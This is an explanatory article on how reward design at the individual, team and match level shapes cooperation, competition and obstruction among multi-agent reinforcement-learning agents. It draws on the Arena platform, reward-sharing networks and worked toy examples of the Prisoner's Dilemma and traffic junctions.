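# How individual, team and match rewards shape cooperation and competition among reinforcement-learning agents

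## Agents that learn from reward in a shared world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect higher rewards later. Multi-agent reinforcement learning applies this method to several programs that act in one environment, such as robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction. The designer can reward each program for what it does by itself, for what its team achieves, or for whether its team beats another team. Depending on that choice, the same programs in the same environment may learn to help, ignore or obstruct one another. The choice does not arise with a single program because, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, there is no distinction between cooperation and competition when there is only one agent.

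### One agent

An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives rewards, each a single number. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and it often gives probabilities (left 70% of the time, right 30%) instead of one fixed choice. An episode is one complete run, such as a match, and the return is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms shrink later rewards before adding them up, multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

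The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a game called level-based foraging as its running example. Robots move around a grid and collect apples. Every robot and every apple has a level, and robots next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. At each step, a robot can move in one of four directions, try to collect an apple, or do nothing. An untrained robot chooses among these six actions at random. Occasionally it tries to collect an apple next to it, succeeds, and receives a reward. The learning algorithm then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely. After thousands of episodes, the robot goes straight to the apples.

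The reward measures only how good the robot's action was and doesn't show which action would have been best. The robot therefore has to keep trying alternatives to find out whether a better one exists, and it loses some reward while doing so.

### Several agents: the Markov game

The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of agents, a set of states the world can be in, and a set of actions for each agent. At every step all agents observe the state and choose their actions at the same moment. The combined choice, called the joint action, determines the probabilities of the next state. Then each agent *i* receives its own reward,

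r_i = R_i(s, a_1, …, a_n, s′),

where *s* is the old state, *s′* the new one and a_1 to a_n are the actions of all *n* agents. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and the joint action and on nothing earlier. In many practical cases each agent sees only part of the state, which makes its task harder but leaves the rest of the model as it is.

Everything in this model except the reward functions R_i describes how the world works, so the designer can change the rewards without changing the world. In the foraging game, one version gives every robot +1 whenever any robot collects an apple, and another rewards only the robots that lifted it. The grid and the moves are the same in both versions, but when only the lifters are rewarded, a robot has a reason to reach a small apple before its neighbour does.

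Because each reward depends on everybody's actions, each agent's learning changes the problem that the others face. Suppose two agents play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. One plays rock too often, so the other learns to play paper. The first agent then learns to play scissors, and paper starts to lose. The second agent's estimate of paper's value is now wrong, even though the rules haven't changed. Albrecht and colleagues call this the moving target problem. Garrido-Merchán shows that if all the other agents keep their policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary one-agent problem and the ordinary guarantees apply. When everyone learns at once, that condition isn't met, so the usual proofs that learning will settle down no longer apply.

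### Three ways to pay a footballer

If a club pays its striker a bonus for every goal the striker scores, the reward is at the individual level. A striker who passes to a teammate in front of an open net gives up a chance of a bonus, so shooting from a poor angle can pay better.

If the club instead pays every player for each goal the team scores, the reward is at the team level. Players now have a reason to make the pass, but they earn nothing for defending. Each player gets five bonuses for a 6–5 defeat and only one for a 1–0 win.

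A bonus given only for winning is a reward at the level of the match, the contest between teams. With this reward, a player with a one-goal lead and a minute left takes the ball to the corner flag and keeps it there to run out the clock. A designer can also combine several levels of reward. *Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019), a toolkit for building multi-agent games, arranges them as a tree with agents as leaves, teams as branches and the match as the root.

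Match-level reward is often zero-sum, meaning that the contestants' rewards add up to zero whatever they do. For example, the winner might get +1 and the loser −1, with 0 to both for a draw. No outcome can then benefit both sides. Small changes to the numbers can break the zero-sum property. Football leagues award three points for a win and one to each side for a draw, so the total is three points after a win but two after a draw. At the opposite extreme from a zero-sum game, all agents receive the same reward, so their interests coincide. Most situations outside board games fall between these extremes. Drivers at a junction all want to avoid a collision, but each would also like to go first.

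### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the best-known example of partly conflicting interests, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect in a single step. Garrido-Merchán's version uses the following rewards, with the row agent's reward first in each cell.

| | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column agent cooperates, the row agent gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the column agent defects, the row agent gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The row agent therefore gets more by defecting whatever the column agent does, and the same is true for the column agent. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

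Mutual defection here is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its own return by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could gain 2 by defecting alone. As *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, a Markov game has no single optimal policy, because the best policy for one agent depends on the policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is the closest substitute, but it is not guaranteed to be good for any agent, and a game may have several.

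A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives exact conditions for two agents. Let R be the reward for mutual cooperation (3 in the table), P for mutual defection (1), T for defecting against a cooperator (5) and S for cooperating with a defector (0). R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that cooperating is better than taking turns exploiting each other. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fear alone gives the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to hunt a hare should do the same.

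The designer can remove the dilemma or turn it into pure competition by changing the rewards and keeping the same actions. If each agent receives the sum of the two numbers in the cell, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is then the better action whatever the other agent does. If each agent instead receives its own number minus the other's, the game becomes zero-sum. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5, the cooperator gets −5, and both get 0 when they choose the same action. Defecting is again the better action, but the pair no longer loses anything when both defect, because mutual cooperation would give them the same reward.

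*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo and colleagues, 2017) extends such dilemmas to Markov games, where cooperating and defecting are whole policies carried out over time rather than single moves. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) divides these sequential dilemmas into two kinds. In a commons dilemma, agents use up a resource they all need. In a public-goods dilemma, some agent has to give up some of its own reward to provide something everyone enjoys, so others can free-ride by taking a share of the group's reward without doing the work that earns it.

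### What a reward makes best, and what learning finds

All the reasoning about the Prisoner's Dilemma concerned incentives, meaning which behaviour is best for an agent given its reward. Garrido-Merchán distinguishes this throughout from the behaviour a learning algorithm arrives at, because the two can differ even when the rewards are the same. The difference shows in an example with no conflict of interest, where two agents each choose X, Y or Z and both receive the number in the cell.

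| | Partner plays X | Partner plays Y | Partner plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays X | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Agent plays Y | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Agent plays Z | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best joint choice is X and X. But early in training the partner still chooses at random, and against a random partner X earns (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3, on average. Y earns about −4.7 and Z about +1.3, so both agents drift towards Z. Once both choose Z, neither gains by switching alone, since that would reduce the reward from 4 to 0. All three matching pairs are Nash equilibria, and Z and Z is the worst of them. Agents that learn independently from such averages therefore end up with 4 when they could have had 10. The reward was already fully shared, so selfishness did not cause this outcome and a more generous reward-sharing scheme would not have prevented it. Algorithms that give more weight to an action's good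 outcomes than to its bad ones can help.

Shared reward also makes it harder to work out which agent's action, and which moment, produced a reward, a problem called credit assignment. Albrecht and colleagues describe three robots that all try to collect the same apple. The two on the right succeed, and all three receive +1. The robot on the left was too weak to contribute, but its algorithm makes it more likely to repeat "collect" because a reward followed that action. The steps that brought it to that spot get the same undeserved credit. A free-rider in the strict sense gains by idling, because it avoids effort that others make. A misled learner may look like a free-rider, but if all agents receive exactly the same total reward, including any penalties for effort, an agent whose work is useful lowers its own return by idling, so its idleness is a failure of learning. Changing the incentives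 addresses free-riding, while a misled learner needs a better estimate of what its own actions contributed, for example by comparing the team's reward with what the team would have earned had that agent done nothing.

How often rewards arrive also matters. A dense reward comes at nearly every step, while a sparse one comes rarely. The footballer's win bonus is very sparse because it comes only once, after ninety minutes of play, and it will rarely reflect the good actions of a beginner that has not yet learned to run. Song and colleagues regard win-or-lose rewards as too sparse to learn from alone, so they add frequent individual rewards, for instance for moving towards a target or keeping a steady speed.

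Bonuses added to an agent's reward may change which behaviour is best, as well as speed up learning. A safe form bases the bonus on the change in a score assigned to the agent's situation, so the agent loses whatever it gained by approaching the ball if it moves away again. Garrido-Merchán notes that bonuses of this form leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged if each agent's bonus depends only on that agent's own information. A bonus that depends on what other agents do has no such guarantee and will generally create a different game, which is sometimes what the designer intends.

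Agents learning to compete usually train through self-play, in which a policy plays against current or past copies of itself. (Some authors also use the term when agents merely share a learning algorithm.) *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) notes that self-play needs no outside opponents and no records of human games. The opposition also improves as the learner does. However, progress is hard to see, because in a symmetrical zero-sum game a policy that plays itself has an average return of zero throughout training, whether it is improving or only cycling through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors. Its strength can be measured only by testing it against opponents from outside the training run, or by training an opponent specifically to beat it and measuring how much that opponent can win.

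## A tree of rewards: five kinds of reward at each level

Arena, a software platform that Song and colleagues presented at AAAI 2020 with 35 games, lets a researcher change what agents earn reward for without changing the rest of the game. For example, players who push each other off a platform can fight until one is left, or fight in two teams of five until one team has nobody left, with the same physics and controls. The researcher drags the players into place in an on-screen tree and picks a reward rule from a list at each node.

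### The five classes

Every rule on the list belongs to one of five classes, which Song and colleagues define by how returns change when an agent changes its policy. G_i is agent *i*'s return, and π_i is its policy, here meaning the adjustable numbers in its neural network. ∂G_i/∂π_j is the rate at which agent *i*'s return changes as agent *j*'s policy changes, with everything else held fixed.

| Class | Condition | In words |
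|---|---|---|
| Non-learnable | ∂G_i/∂π_i = 0 | No agent can affect its own return |
| Isolated | ∂G_i/∂π_j = 0 for all j ≠ i | No agent can affect another's return |
| Competitive | ∂(G_1 + … + G_n)/∂π_i = 0 | No agent can affect the total |
| Collaborative | ∂G_j/∂G_i ≥ 0 for all pairs | No agent gains by another's loss |
| Mixed | None of the above | Interests partly coincide and partly conflict |

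Each condition must hold for all agents, all policies they could adopt and all random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes every chance event in a simulated episode. The isolated category excludes non-learnable rewards, and the competitive and collaborative categories exclude both non-learnable and isolated rewards.

The non-learnable class includes some odd cases, such as two robots in separate rooms, each rewarded for the apples the other collects. Their returns may vary a great deal, but neither robot can affect its own return, so neither has anything to learn.

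The competitive class is wider than zero-sum games because the agents' total reward only has to be constant. Song and colleagues give the example of a stock of resources that always runs out by the end of the episode, with each agent rewarded for its share. Another of their examples is a fight to the death in which the reward depends on the order of dying. Finishing earlier can also be better, as in card games where the first player to get rid of all their cards wins.

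Rock-paper-scissors has a competitive reward, and the game is small enough to check this by hand. An episode lasts one step, and a policy is a choice of rock, paper or scissors. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw, so the total is 0 in all nine combinations of choices. A player facing rock can raise its return from 0 to 1 by switching from rock to paper, so the reward isn't non-learnable. The return also depends on the opponent's choice, so the reward isn't isolated.

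The Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section is mixed. It fails this test because its totals are 6, 5 and 2, and it isn't collaborative because when an agent switches to defecting against a cooperator, it gains 2 and the other agent loses 3.

### Four ants and two boxes

Song and colleagues illustrate the tree with a race between two pairs of robot ants, each pair pushing its own box towards a target. Every ant has an isolated reward at the individual level for basic movement, such as walking forward. At the team level, both ants in a pair receive a collaborative reward for the distance their box moves. At the match level, a competitive reward depends on which box reaches the target first. Each ant's final reward is a weighted sum of the three:

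reward = w_agent × walking + w_team × box distance + w_match × result.

Suppose the weights are 1 for each metre an ant walks, 5 for each metre its box moves, and 50 for a win, with nothing for a defeat. (These weights and the distances below are invented.) If the ant walks 12 metres while helping its partner push the box 10 metres, and they win, it gets 12 + 50 + 50 = 112. If it walks 30 metres and leaves its partner to push alone, the box moves only 4 metres and the pair loses. The ant then gets 30 + 20 + 0 = 50, so it does better by helping to push.

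With weights of 5, 1 and 10, pushing the box earns 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 and walking away from it earns 150 + 4 + 0 = 154. The tree and the three reward rules haven't changed, but the ant now earns more by walking away.

Trees can have more than three levels, with small teams forming larger ones. According to the Arena toolkit's documentation, they can also be lopsided, or change during an episode as agents die or new ones appear. The nodes also determine when a team is out of the game, as Ding (2020) explains in *Arena Platform for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. By default, a team of two survives until both members are dead, but the designer can make the first death eliminate the team. If teams are rewarded for outlasting each other, the second setting gives each agent a much stronger reason to protect its partner, even though the reward rule is the same.

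### Why a race needs more than a prize

In Arena's Crossroads game, agents must reach a target on the far side of a junction. The two-player version has one player per team, so it needs no team reward. Its default settings weight an individual reward for approaching the target at 1 and a match reward for finishing order at 100.

The individual reward helps at the beginning of training, when the players seldom reach the target and the reward for finishing order is too sparse to learn from. Robot ants need it even more, because their policy has to set a force for every joint and random forces rarely make an ant walk. A race between two ants uses the same weights of 1 and 100, plus a penalty when an ant's head points down. Arena's other ready-made individual rewards include penalties for using energy and for applying a large force.

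Once the players can cross, the prize for winning should matter more, so it has a weight of 100. But the balance between the rewards depends on their units as well as their weights. If a win counts as 1 and a full crossing earns 10 points for progress (another invented figure), the winner gets 110 points, 100 of them from winning. If the designer measured progress in units a hundred times smaller, the crossing would earn 1,000 points and winning would add only 100 more.

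Some individual rewards also keep affecting behaviour after they stop being useful. A bonus for approaching the target need not distort behaviour if the agent loses it by retreating. A penalty for using energy isn't cancelled in this way, so an agent may keep saving energy when a sprint would win the race. A designer can limit this by giving the match reward a large weight, as here, or by changing the weights during training, as OpenAI did with the "team spirit" setting of its Dota 2 agents.

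### Checking a reward by running the game

Researchers can also write their own reward rules, and Arena includes a check that a rule belongs to the intended class. The check relies on samples because a neural network has too many possible settings to try them all. To test whether a reward is isolated, the program draws a random seed, a policy for every agent, and two agents, *i* and *j*. It runs an episode and records agent *i*'s return. Then it gives agent *j* a different policy and reruns the episode with everything else, including the seed, unchanged. If agent *i*'s return changes, the reward is not isolated. Otherwise, the program draws another sample, and it accepts the reward as isolated after N samples without a change.

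In the other tests, the program also changes one agent's policy. For a competitive reward, it checks that the total return stays the same. For a collaborative reward, it checks that no other agent's return moves in the opposite direction to that agent's.

The conditions have to hold for all policies, so one counterexample is enough to reject a reward. A reward that passes N samples could still fail on policies the program didn't try, which is why Song and colleagues call a positive result approximate. If one sample in 1,000 would reveal a violation, a check with 100 samples would miss it about 90% of the time, and a check with 3,000 would still miss it about 5% of the time.

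Drawing policies at random makes this problem worse. Two untrained drivers may wander without meeting, so a reward for a quick crossing looks isolated. After training, both drive straight for the middle of the junction, where each can delay the other. In such cases, violations are most common among skilled policies, which random sampling is least likely to produce. A designer could repeat the check on trained agents to at least cover the behaviour that matters in practice.

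The mixed class is an exception because a reward is mixed if it fails the other four tests. One counterexample to each test is therefore enough to prove that a reward is mixed, but sampling can never prove that it isn't.

A rejection is reliable only if the seed controls every chance event. Arena's games involve a lot of chance. When Song and colleagues repeated the same 1,000 actions 1,000 times, the games played out in about 922 different ways on average, while a well-known set of Atari games showed no variation. If the seed didn't control some of this randomness, an agent's return could change between the two episodes for reasons unrelated to the other agent's policy, and the check would reject an isolated reward.

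### Problems with the definitions

The condition for collaborative reward is the least sound of the five because it treats one agent's return as a function of another's. Both returns depend on the agents' policies, and the same gain for one agent can come with a gain or a loss for the other. For example, a driver might save two seconds by taking a line that leaves its neighbour more room, or by cutting in front of it. The derivative of the neighbour's return with respect to the driver's would be positive in the first case and negative in the second, so it has no single value.

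It may also be undefined. Suppose three agents race for a prize of 1, and the third is too far behind to win but can block either of the others, and so decide which of them wins. If it switches which rival it blocks, one rival's return rises by 1, the other's falls by 1 and its own stays at 0. The total is constant, as the competitive condition requires, but calculating the derivatives with respect to the third agent's return would require dividing by zero. Song and colleagues also give a second version of the competitive condition, written with these derivatives, and a proof that the two versions are equivalent. The proof involves the same division, so it doesn't cover this case.

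The collaborative condition makes better sense as a rule that whenever an agent raises its own return by changing its policy, nobody else's return falls. The sampling check comes close to testing this. But an agent could still ruin a teammate's return without breaking the rule, as long as its own return didn't change.

A second difficulty is that the same reward code can belong to different classes in different worlds, because the classes describe returns in a particular world. Song and colleagues label a reward for crossing the junction quickly as isolated, and its code refers to only one agent. Yet agents trained on it crash into each other in the middle, so each agent's return depends on what the others do, and the reward is mixed under the formula. It would be isolated if each agent had its own bridge. Similarly, a reward for each agent's share of the food is competitive only if the food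 always runs out. Arena's game Fight for Food meets that condition by ending the episode when no food is left.

Adding rewards together can also change their class. In the default Crossroads game, suppose that one of the two players always wins, so the match rewards always total 100. The individual progress rewards are labelled isolated and the match rewards competitive, but adding them produces a mixed game. The sum isn't competitive, because the progress rewards have no fixed total, since both players may cross or one may get stuck. It isn't collaborative either, because a player can gain by getting in the other's way. The labels in a reward tree describe only its parts, so a designer who wants to know what the agents will gain from has to work out the weighted sum.

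### What became of Arena

The latest news on Song and colleagues' project page is from January 2020, when they rebuilt their training code on a different software library. Arena's instructions still specify a 2018 version of the Unity editor. Ding wrote a hands-on chapter about Arena for a reinforcement learning textbook, but Ding was one of its developers, so the chapter isn't evidence that outsiders used it.

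Arena still appears in comparisons of multi-agent games. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark based on fighting games, lists it for its team mode and continuous controls, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the comparison. Both discuss Arena as a collection of games and leave out its classes of reward.

### From trees to networks

Arena's standard team rewards treat all members of a team alike, but real relationships are often one-sided, as between a bodyguard and a client. *Reward-Sharing Relational Networks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Haeri, Ahmadzadeh and Jerath, 2022) uses a table of weights instead of the tree, in which w_ij sets how much agent *j*'s reward counts for agent *i*. Rewards are individual if every agent has a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest, and all agents receive the same shared reward if every weight is 1.

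The simplest way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum, w_i1 r_1 + w_i2 r_2 + …, but Haeri and colleagues got much better results with a product, in which each reward is raised to the power of its weight:

r_1^w_i1 × r_2^w_i2 × …

The choice between sum and product matters when one agent is struggling. In the experiment, three agents tried to reach three landmarks, and the third agent moved more slowly than the others. An agent's own reward was at most 1 and dropped to 0 if the agent was more than 0.2 units from the nearest landmark. If all weights are 1 and the two fast agents are on landmarks while the slow one is still far away, the sum gives each agent 2 out of a possible 3, so the fast agents have little left to gain by helping. The product gives every agent 0 until the slow one reaches a landmark.

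Haeri and colleagues trained six networks for 500,000 episodes and tested them for another 5,000. The agents could push one another, which turned out to be important.

| Network | Whose rewards count for agents 1, 2 and 3 (agent 3 is slow) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survivalist | Each agent's own | The fast agents do well and push agent 3 away from landmarks |
| Communitarian | Everyone's, for all three | All do about equally well, and a fast agent pushes agent 3 to a landmark first |
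| Authoritarian | Agents 1 and 2: their own and agent 3's; agent 3: its own | One or both fast agents help agent 3, then go to landmarks themselves |
| Collapsed authoritarian | Agent 3's, for all three | The fast agents help agent 3, then hover around it or wander off |
| Tribal | Each agent's own and the next one's, in a circle | All do about equally well |
| Collapsed tribal | Only the next agent's, in a circle | Agent 3 does well with agent 2's help, and agent 1 does badly |

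In the survivalist network, agent 3 ended up collecting less than it had when it moved at random at the start of training. The fast agents gave up some of their own reward in the communitarian network, where agent 3 did about as well as them.

Under Arena's definitions, both the communitarian and the collapsed authoritarian network are collaborative, because all three agents receive identical rewards in each. But the communitarian network spreads success evenly, while the authoritarian one serves a single agent. Who benefits therefore depends on which achievements count toward the shared score, as well as on whether the reward is shared.

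The collapsed tribal network closely resembles the example of the two robots in separate rooms. Agent 3 earns reward only when agent 1 succeeds, but it is too slow to influence agent 1 much, so it has little to learn from. Haeri and colleagues had also expected agent 1 to push agent 2 to a landmark once agent 2 had finished helping agent 3. The reward favoured this, but agent 1 never learned to do it, perhaps because the two agents were equally fast.

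This is a small experiment, with three agents and fixed landmarks, and the accounts of who helped whom come partly from watching videos. It also does not settle how to represent rivalry, for which Haeri and colleagues suggest negative weights as a next step. A weight of −1 for the opponent in a sum produces the same zero-sum game as subtracting the other agent's reward did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The same weight in a product means dividing by the opponent's reward, which is undefined when that reward is 0, as it often was in this experiment.

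Agents can also share reward by voluntarily giving some of it away, as they do in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023). If each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives 40% of its reward to the other, defecting against a cooperator leaves an agent with 60% of 5, which is 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. Against a defector, it gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. With any transfer above 40%, cooperating is better in both cases. Transfers leave the total reward unchanged, whereas a network in which all the weights are 1 counts every reward once for each agent.

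Gao and Ventresca (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior*, point out that Haeri and colleagues tested their networks only in a cooperative setting. Gao and Ventresca's scheme places agents in a social network and adds some of their neighbours' rewards to each agent's own. It can count all directly linked neighbours, only those who form a closed triangle with the agent, or only those on the shortest path to the agent that connects the most others. They trained groups of 5 to 20 agents in two social dilemmas. In Harvest, agents pick apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. In Cleanup, someone has to clear waste from the water supply before apples will grow.

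The choice of neighbours changed how often agents attacked one another in Harvest and how much cleaning each did in Cleanup. Agents in similar positions in the network changed their behaviour in similar ways. Gao and Ventresca aimed to observe these effects, not to resolve the dilemmas, so their results are better evidence that the pattern of sharing matters than of which pattern a designer should choose.

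## The crossroads: traffic jams, waiting for teammates and blocking rivals

Song and colleagues tested their reward tree on Crossroads, where agents that can move and turn must reach a target on the far side of a junction. They kept this task the same in three experiments and changed what they rewarded the agents for. In the table, T_i is the time agent *i* takes to cross.

| Reward | Formula for agent *i* | What the trained agents did |
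|---|---|---|
| Own time | −T_i | Rushed forward, crashed in the middle and caused a jam |
| Last arrival, the same for everyone | −max(T_1, …, T_n) | Waited for one another, so that all got across efficiently |
| First team across | 1 if its team is the first to get every member across, otherwise 0 | One agent blocked the rivals' road until its teammates were over, then followed them |

The minus signs are an interpretation. Song and colleagues write that all agents in the second experiment are "rewarded with the time" the last one takes, which, read literally, would reward them for taking longer.

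Their account of the behaviour is barely longer than this table and contains no measurements. An example with invented times, using a junction small enough to solve by hand, helps show which of the three results the rewards can explain.

### Rushing into a jam

Two drivers approach on crossing roads, and each either rushes or waits. If one rushes and the other waits, the one who rushes gets across in 2 s and the one who waits in 4 s. If both wait, they lose time working out who should move, and each takes 6 s. If both rush, they collide and take 8 s each. The row driver's time comes first in each cell, and lower is better.

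| | Column driver rushes | Column driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Row driver rushes | 8, 8 | 2, 4 |
| Row driver waits | 4, 2 | 6, 6 |

Suppose each driver's reward depends only on its own time. If the other driver waits, rushing takes 2 s and waiting takes 6 s, so rushing is better. If the other driver rushes, rushing takes 8 s and waiting takes 4 s, so waiting is better. There are therefore two Nash equilibria in which one driver always rushes and the other always waits, and neither involves a collision.

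There is also a third equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. If the column driver rushes with probability *p*, the row driver's average time is

- 8p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 6p for rushing,
- 4p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 2p for waiting.

The two are equal when p = 1/2. When each driver rushes half the time, neither can do better by changing only its own habits. Both rush in 25% of crossings, both wait in another 25%, and the average crossing takes 5 s, compared with the 3 s it would take with a fixed order.

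So selfish reward doesn't necessarily cause a jam. This game isn't a social dilemma in the sense defined earlier, because a driver would rather wait while the other rushes (4 s) than have both wait (6 s). The result at Arena's junction needs further explanation, and there are several candidates.

One possibility is that the jams were not very frequent. Song and colleagues write that the agents "easily crash", which could mean that they collided in every crossing or in one out of four, the rate expected under the random equilibrium.

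Another possible explanation is that collisions at the real junction caused little delay. If a collision in the toy game led to a crossing time of 3.5 s instead of 8 s, rushing would be better than waiting, which takes 4 s, even when the other driver rushes. Both drivers would then rush every time. A designer could try to prevent this by adding a penalty for collisions, which would leave the reward just as selfish.

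The jam could also be a stage in learning. Early in training, each driver is still wandering, so the two seldom reach the junction at the same moment. Rushing then takes about 2 s, so both learn to rush. They start to collide only once they have become good at it, and the jam lasts until one of them discovers that stopping short of the junction is quicker. If training ends before that happens, the drivers still jam even though a different behaviour would earn them more reward.

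Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) measured a similar problem in drone racing in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small quadcopters in simulation to fly through a series of gates. Some trained alone and received no information about other drones. When four copies of a policy trained this way raced each other, they all took the same line, and the probability of a collision at the first gate was 85%. No reward could have taught these drones to give way, because they could not detect each other.

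### Waiting, and who goes first

Now suppose each driver's reward is minus the time of the last arrival. The last arrival comes after 8 s if both rush, 6 s if both wait, and 4 s if one rushes and the other waits. The two equilibria with a fixed order remain, and each is now the best possible outcome for both drivers.

The random equilibrium also still exists, but drivers rush less often. Against a driver who rushes with probability *q*, the average time of the last arrival is 4 + 4q for rushing and 6 − 2q for waiting. These are equal when q = 1/3, so both drivers rush in 1/9 of crossings (about 11%). The shared reward more than halves the collisions, but both drivers now wait in 4/9 of crossings (about 44%), which also wastes time.

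At this equilibrium, the last driver arrives after 5.33 s on average, compared with 5.5 s when both drivers were selfish and rushed half the time. Sharing the reward therefore saves about a sixth of a second. Fixing who goes first cuts the time to 4 s, saving another 1.33 s. The shared reward alone can't determine the order, because it is the same whichever driver goes first.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) studied the general case of agents that all receive the same reward and use the same strategy. They proved that if no small change to the shared strategy improves the reward, no agent can improve it by changing its own strategy alone, however large the change. They also identified broad classes of games in which such a solution is unstable when agents change their strategies together but in different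 ways.

In the toy junction, if the column driver rushes a third of the time, the average last arrival stays at 5.33 s however often the row driver rushes. But if both start at a third, and one driver's rate of rushing rises by *d* while the other's falls by *d*, the average drops to 5.33 − 6d² seconds. With d = 0.2, for example, one driver rushes 53% of the time and the other 13%, and the average is 5.09 s.

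Two agents that learn separately can come to behave differently in this way, since small accidental differences between them tend to grow. Two copies of one policy can do so only if their observations distinguish them. Traffic rules often provide such a distinction. A rule to give way to the right works for two drivers on crossing roads, but if four arrive at once, one from each direction, each has another driver on its right and nobody moves.

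Geles and colleagues also trained four drones together, each with its own policy and information about the others. The drones settled on different but compatible racing lines and avoided each other almost perfectly. But when copies of any one of these policies raced each other, they completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing, because each policy had learned to fly with three particular partners rather than to avoid drones in general. In four-drone races, drones that had trained against a changing set of opponents, including earlier versions of themselves, completed about 90% of the race.

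This experiment also supports the toy game's first lesson, that agents don't need a shared reward to stay out of each other's way. But the reward in these experiments includes an adjustable term for how close a drone comes to its opponents, so a reward for speed alone might have produced less careful flying.

At Arena's junction, the agents with the last-arrival reward learned to "wait for each other". Song and colleagues don't explain what determined which agent waited. If the same agent always went first, the agents had probably learned fixed roles, which might fail with new partners. If the agent nearer to the junction went first, they had learned something closer to a traffic rule. Fixed roles and a traffic rule would look alike in a short video, and only a test with unfamiliar partners would distinguish them.

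The last-arrival reward has a weakness too, because it counts only the slowest agent's time. Crossing times of 2 s and 4 s give the same reward as 4 s and 4 s, so an agent that is sure not to be last has no reason to hurry. In a large group, most agents' actions make no difference to the reward in most episodes, which makes credit assignment harder. Basing every agent's reward on the sum of all the crossing times would avoid this. In the toy game's random equilibrium under that reward, each driver rushes 3/8 of the time and both rush in 14% of crossings, slightly more than under the last-arrival reward.

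### Why blocking pays only when the reward compares teams

In the third experiment, agents received 1 if their team was the first to get everyone across and 0 if it wasn't. A second toy game shows why this reward can make it worthwhile to block the road. Two equal teams each need 8 s to get all their members across. If neither blocks the other, they tie, and each has an equal chance of being declared the winner. If one team puts a member in the rivals' lane, its other members get across in 8 s and the blocker then needs 3 s to reach the target, so the team finishes after 11 s. The rivals can't start until the blocker leaves. They then need another 6 s, so they finish after 14 s and the blocking team wins.

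| | No blocking | One team blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking team's time | 8 s | 11 s |
| Rivals' time | 8 s | 14 s |
| Blocking team's reward if its own time counts | −8 | −11 |
| Blocking team's reward if only winning counts | 0.5 on average | 1 |

When the reward depends on the team's own time, blocking loses the team 3 points and gains it nothing, because the formula doesn't include the rivals' delay. A reward for winning depends only on the order in which the teams finish, so the team isn't penalised for its own delay, and blocking raises its chance of winning from even to certain.

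The same arithmetic applies to a mixture of the two. Suppose a team loses 1 point per second and gains *W* points for winning. Blocking then changes its average reward by 0.5*W* − 3, which is an increase if *W* is greater than 6. A reward can also encourage blocking without depending on rank. If a team loses 1 point for each second of its own time and gains *k* points for each second of the rivals' time, blocking changes its reward by 6*k* − 3, which is an increase if *k* is greater than 0.5. Any reward that rises when the rivals do badly gives a team some incentive to obstruct them, but obstruction increases its total reward only if the gain from the rivals doing worse exceeds what the team loses by obstructing them.

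The comparison between teams explains why the delay is worthwhile, and the shared team reward explains why any agent would do the blocking. The blocker is the last of its team to arrive, so if each agent's reward depended on its own finishing position, it would do better to stop blocking and head for the target. With a team reward, it receives the same 1 as the teammates it let through. It still has to follow them eventually, because the team wins only when all its members are across. If the reward went to the team with the first agent across, or with most of its agents across, the blocker could stay in the road for the whole episode.

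When both teams can block, they can waste more time without changing the reward. Suppose that if both block, both finish after 17 s (another invented figure) and each wins half the matches. A team facing a blocker then wins half its matches if it blocks and none if it doesn't. Blocking is the better choice whatever the rivals do, so both teams block, and both take 17 s instead of 8 s for the same even chance of winning. The two teams' rewards add up to 1 in either case, so a designer who cares about getting traffic through the junction would have to measure crossing times separately.

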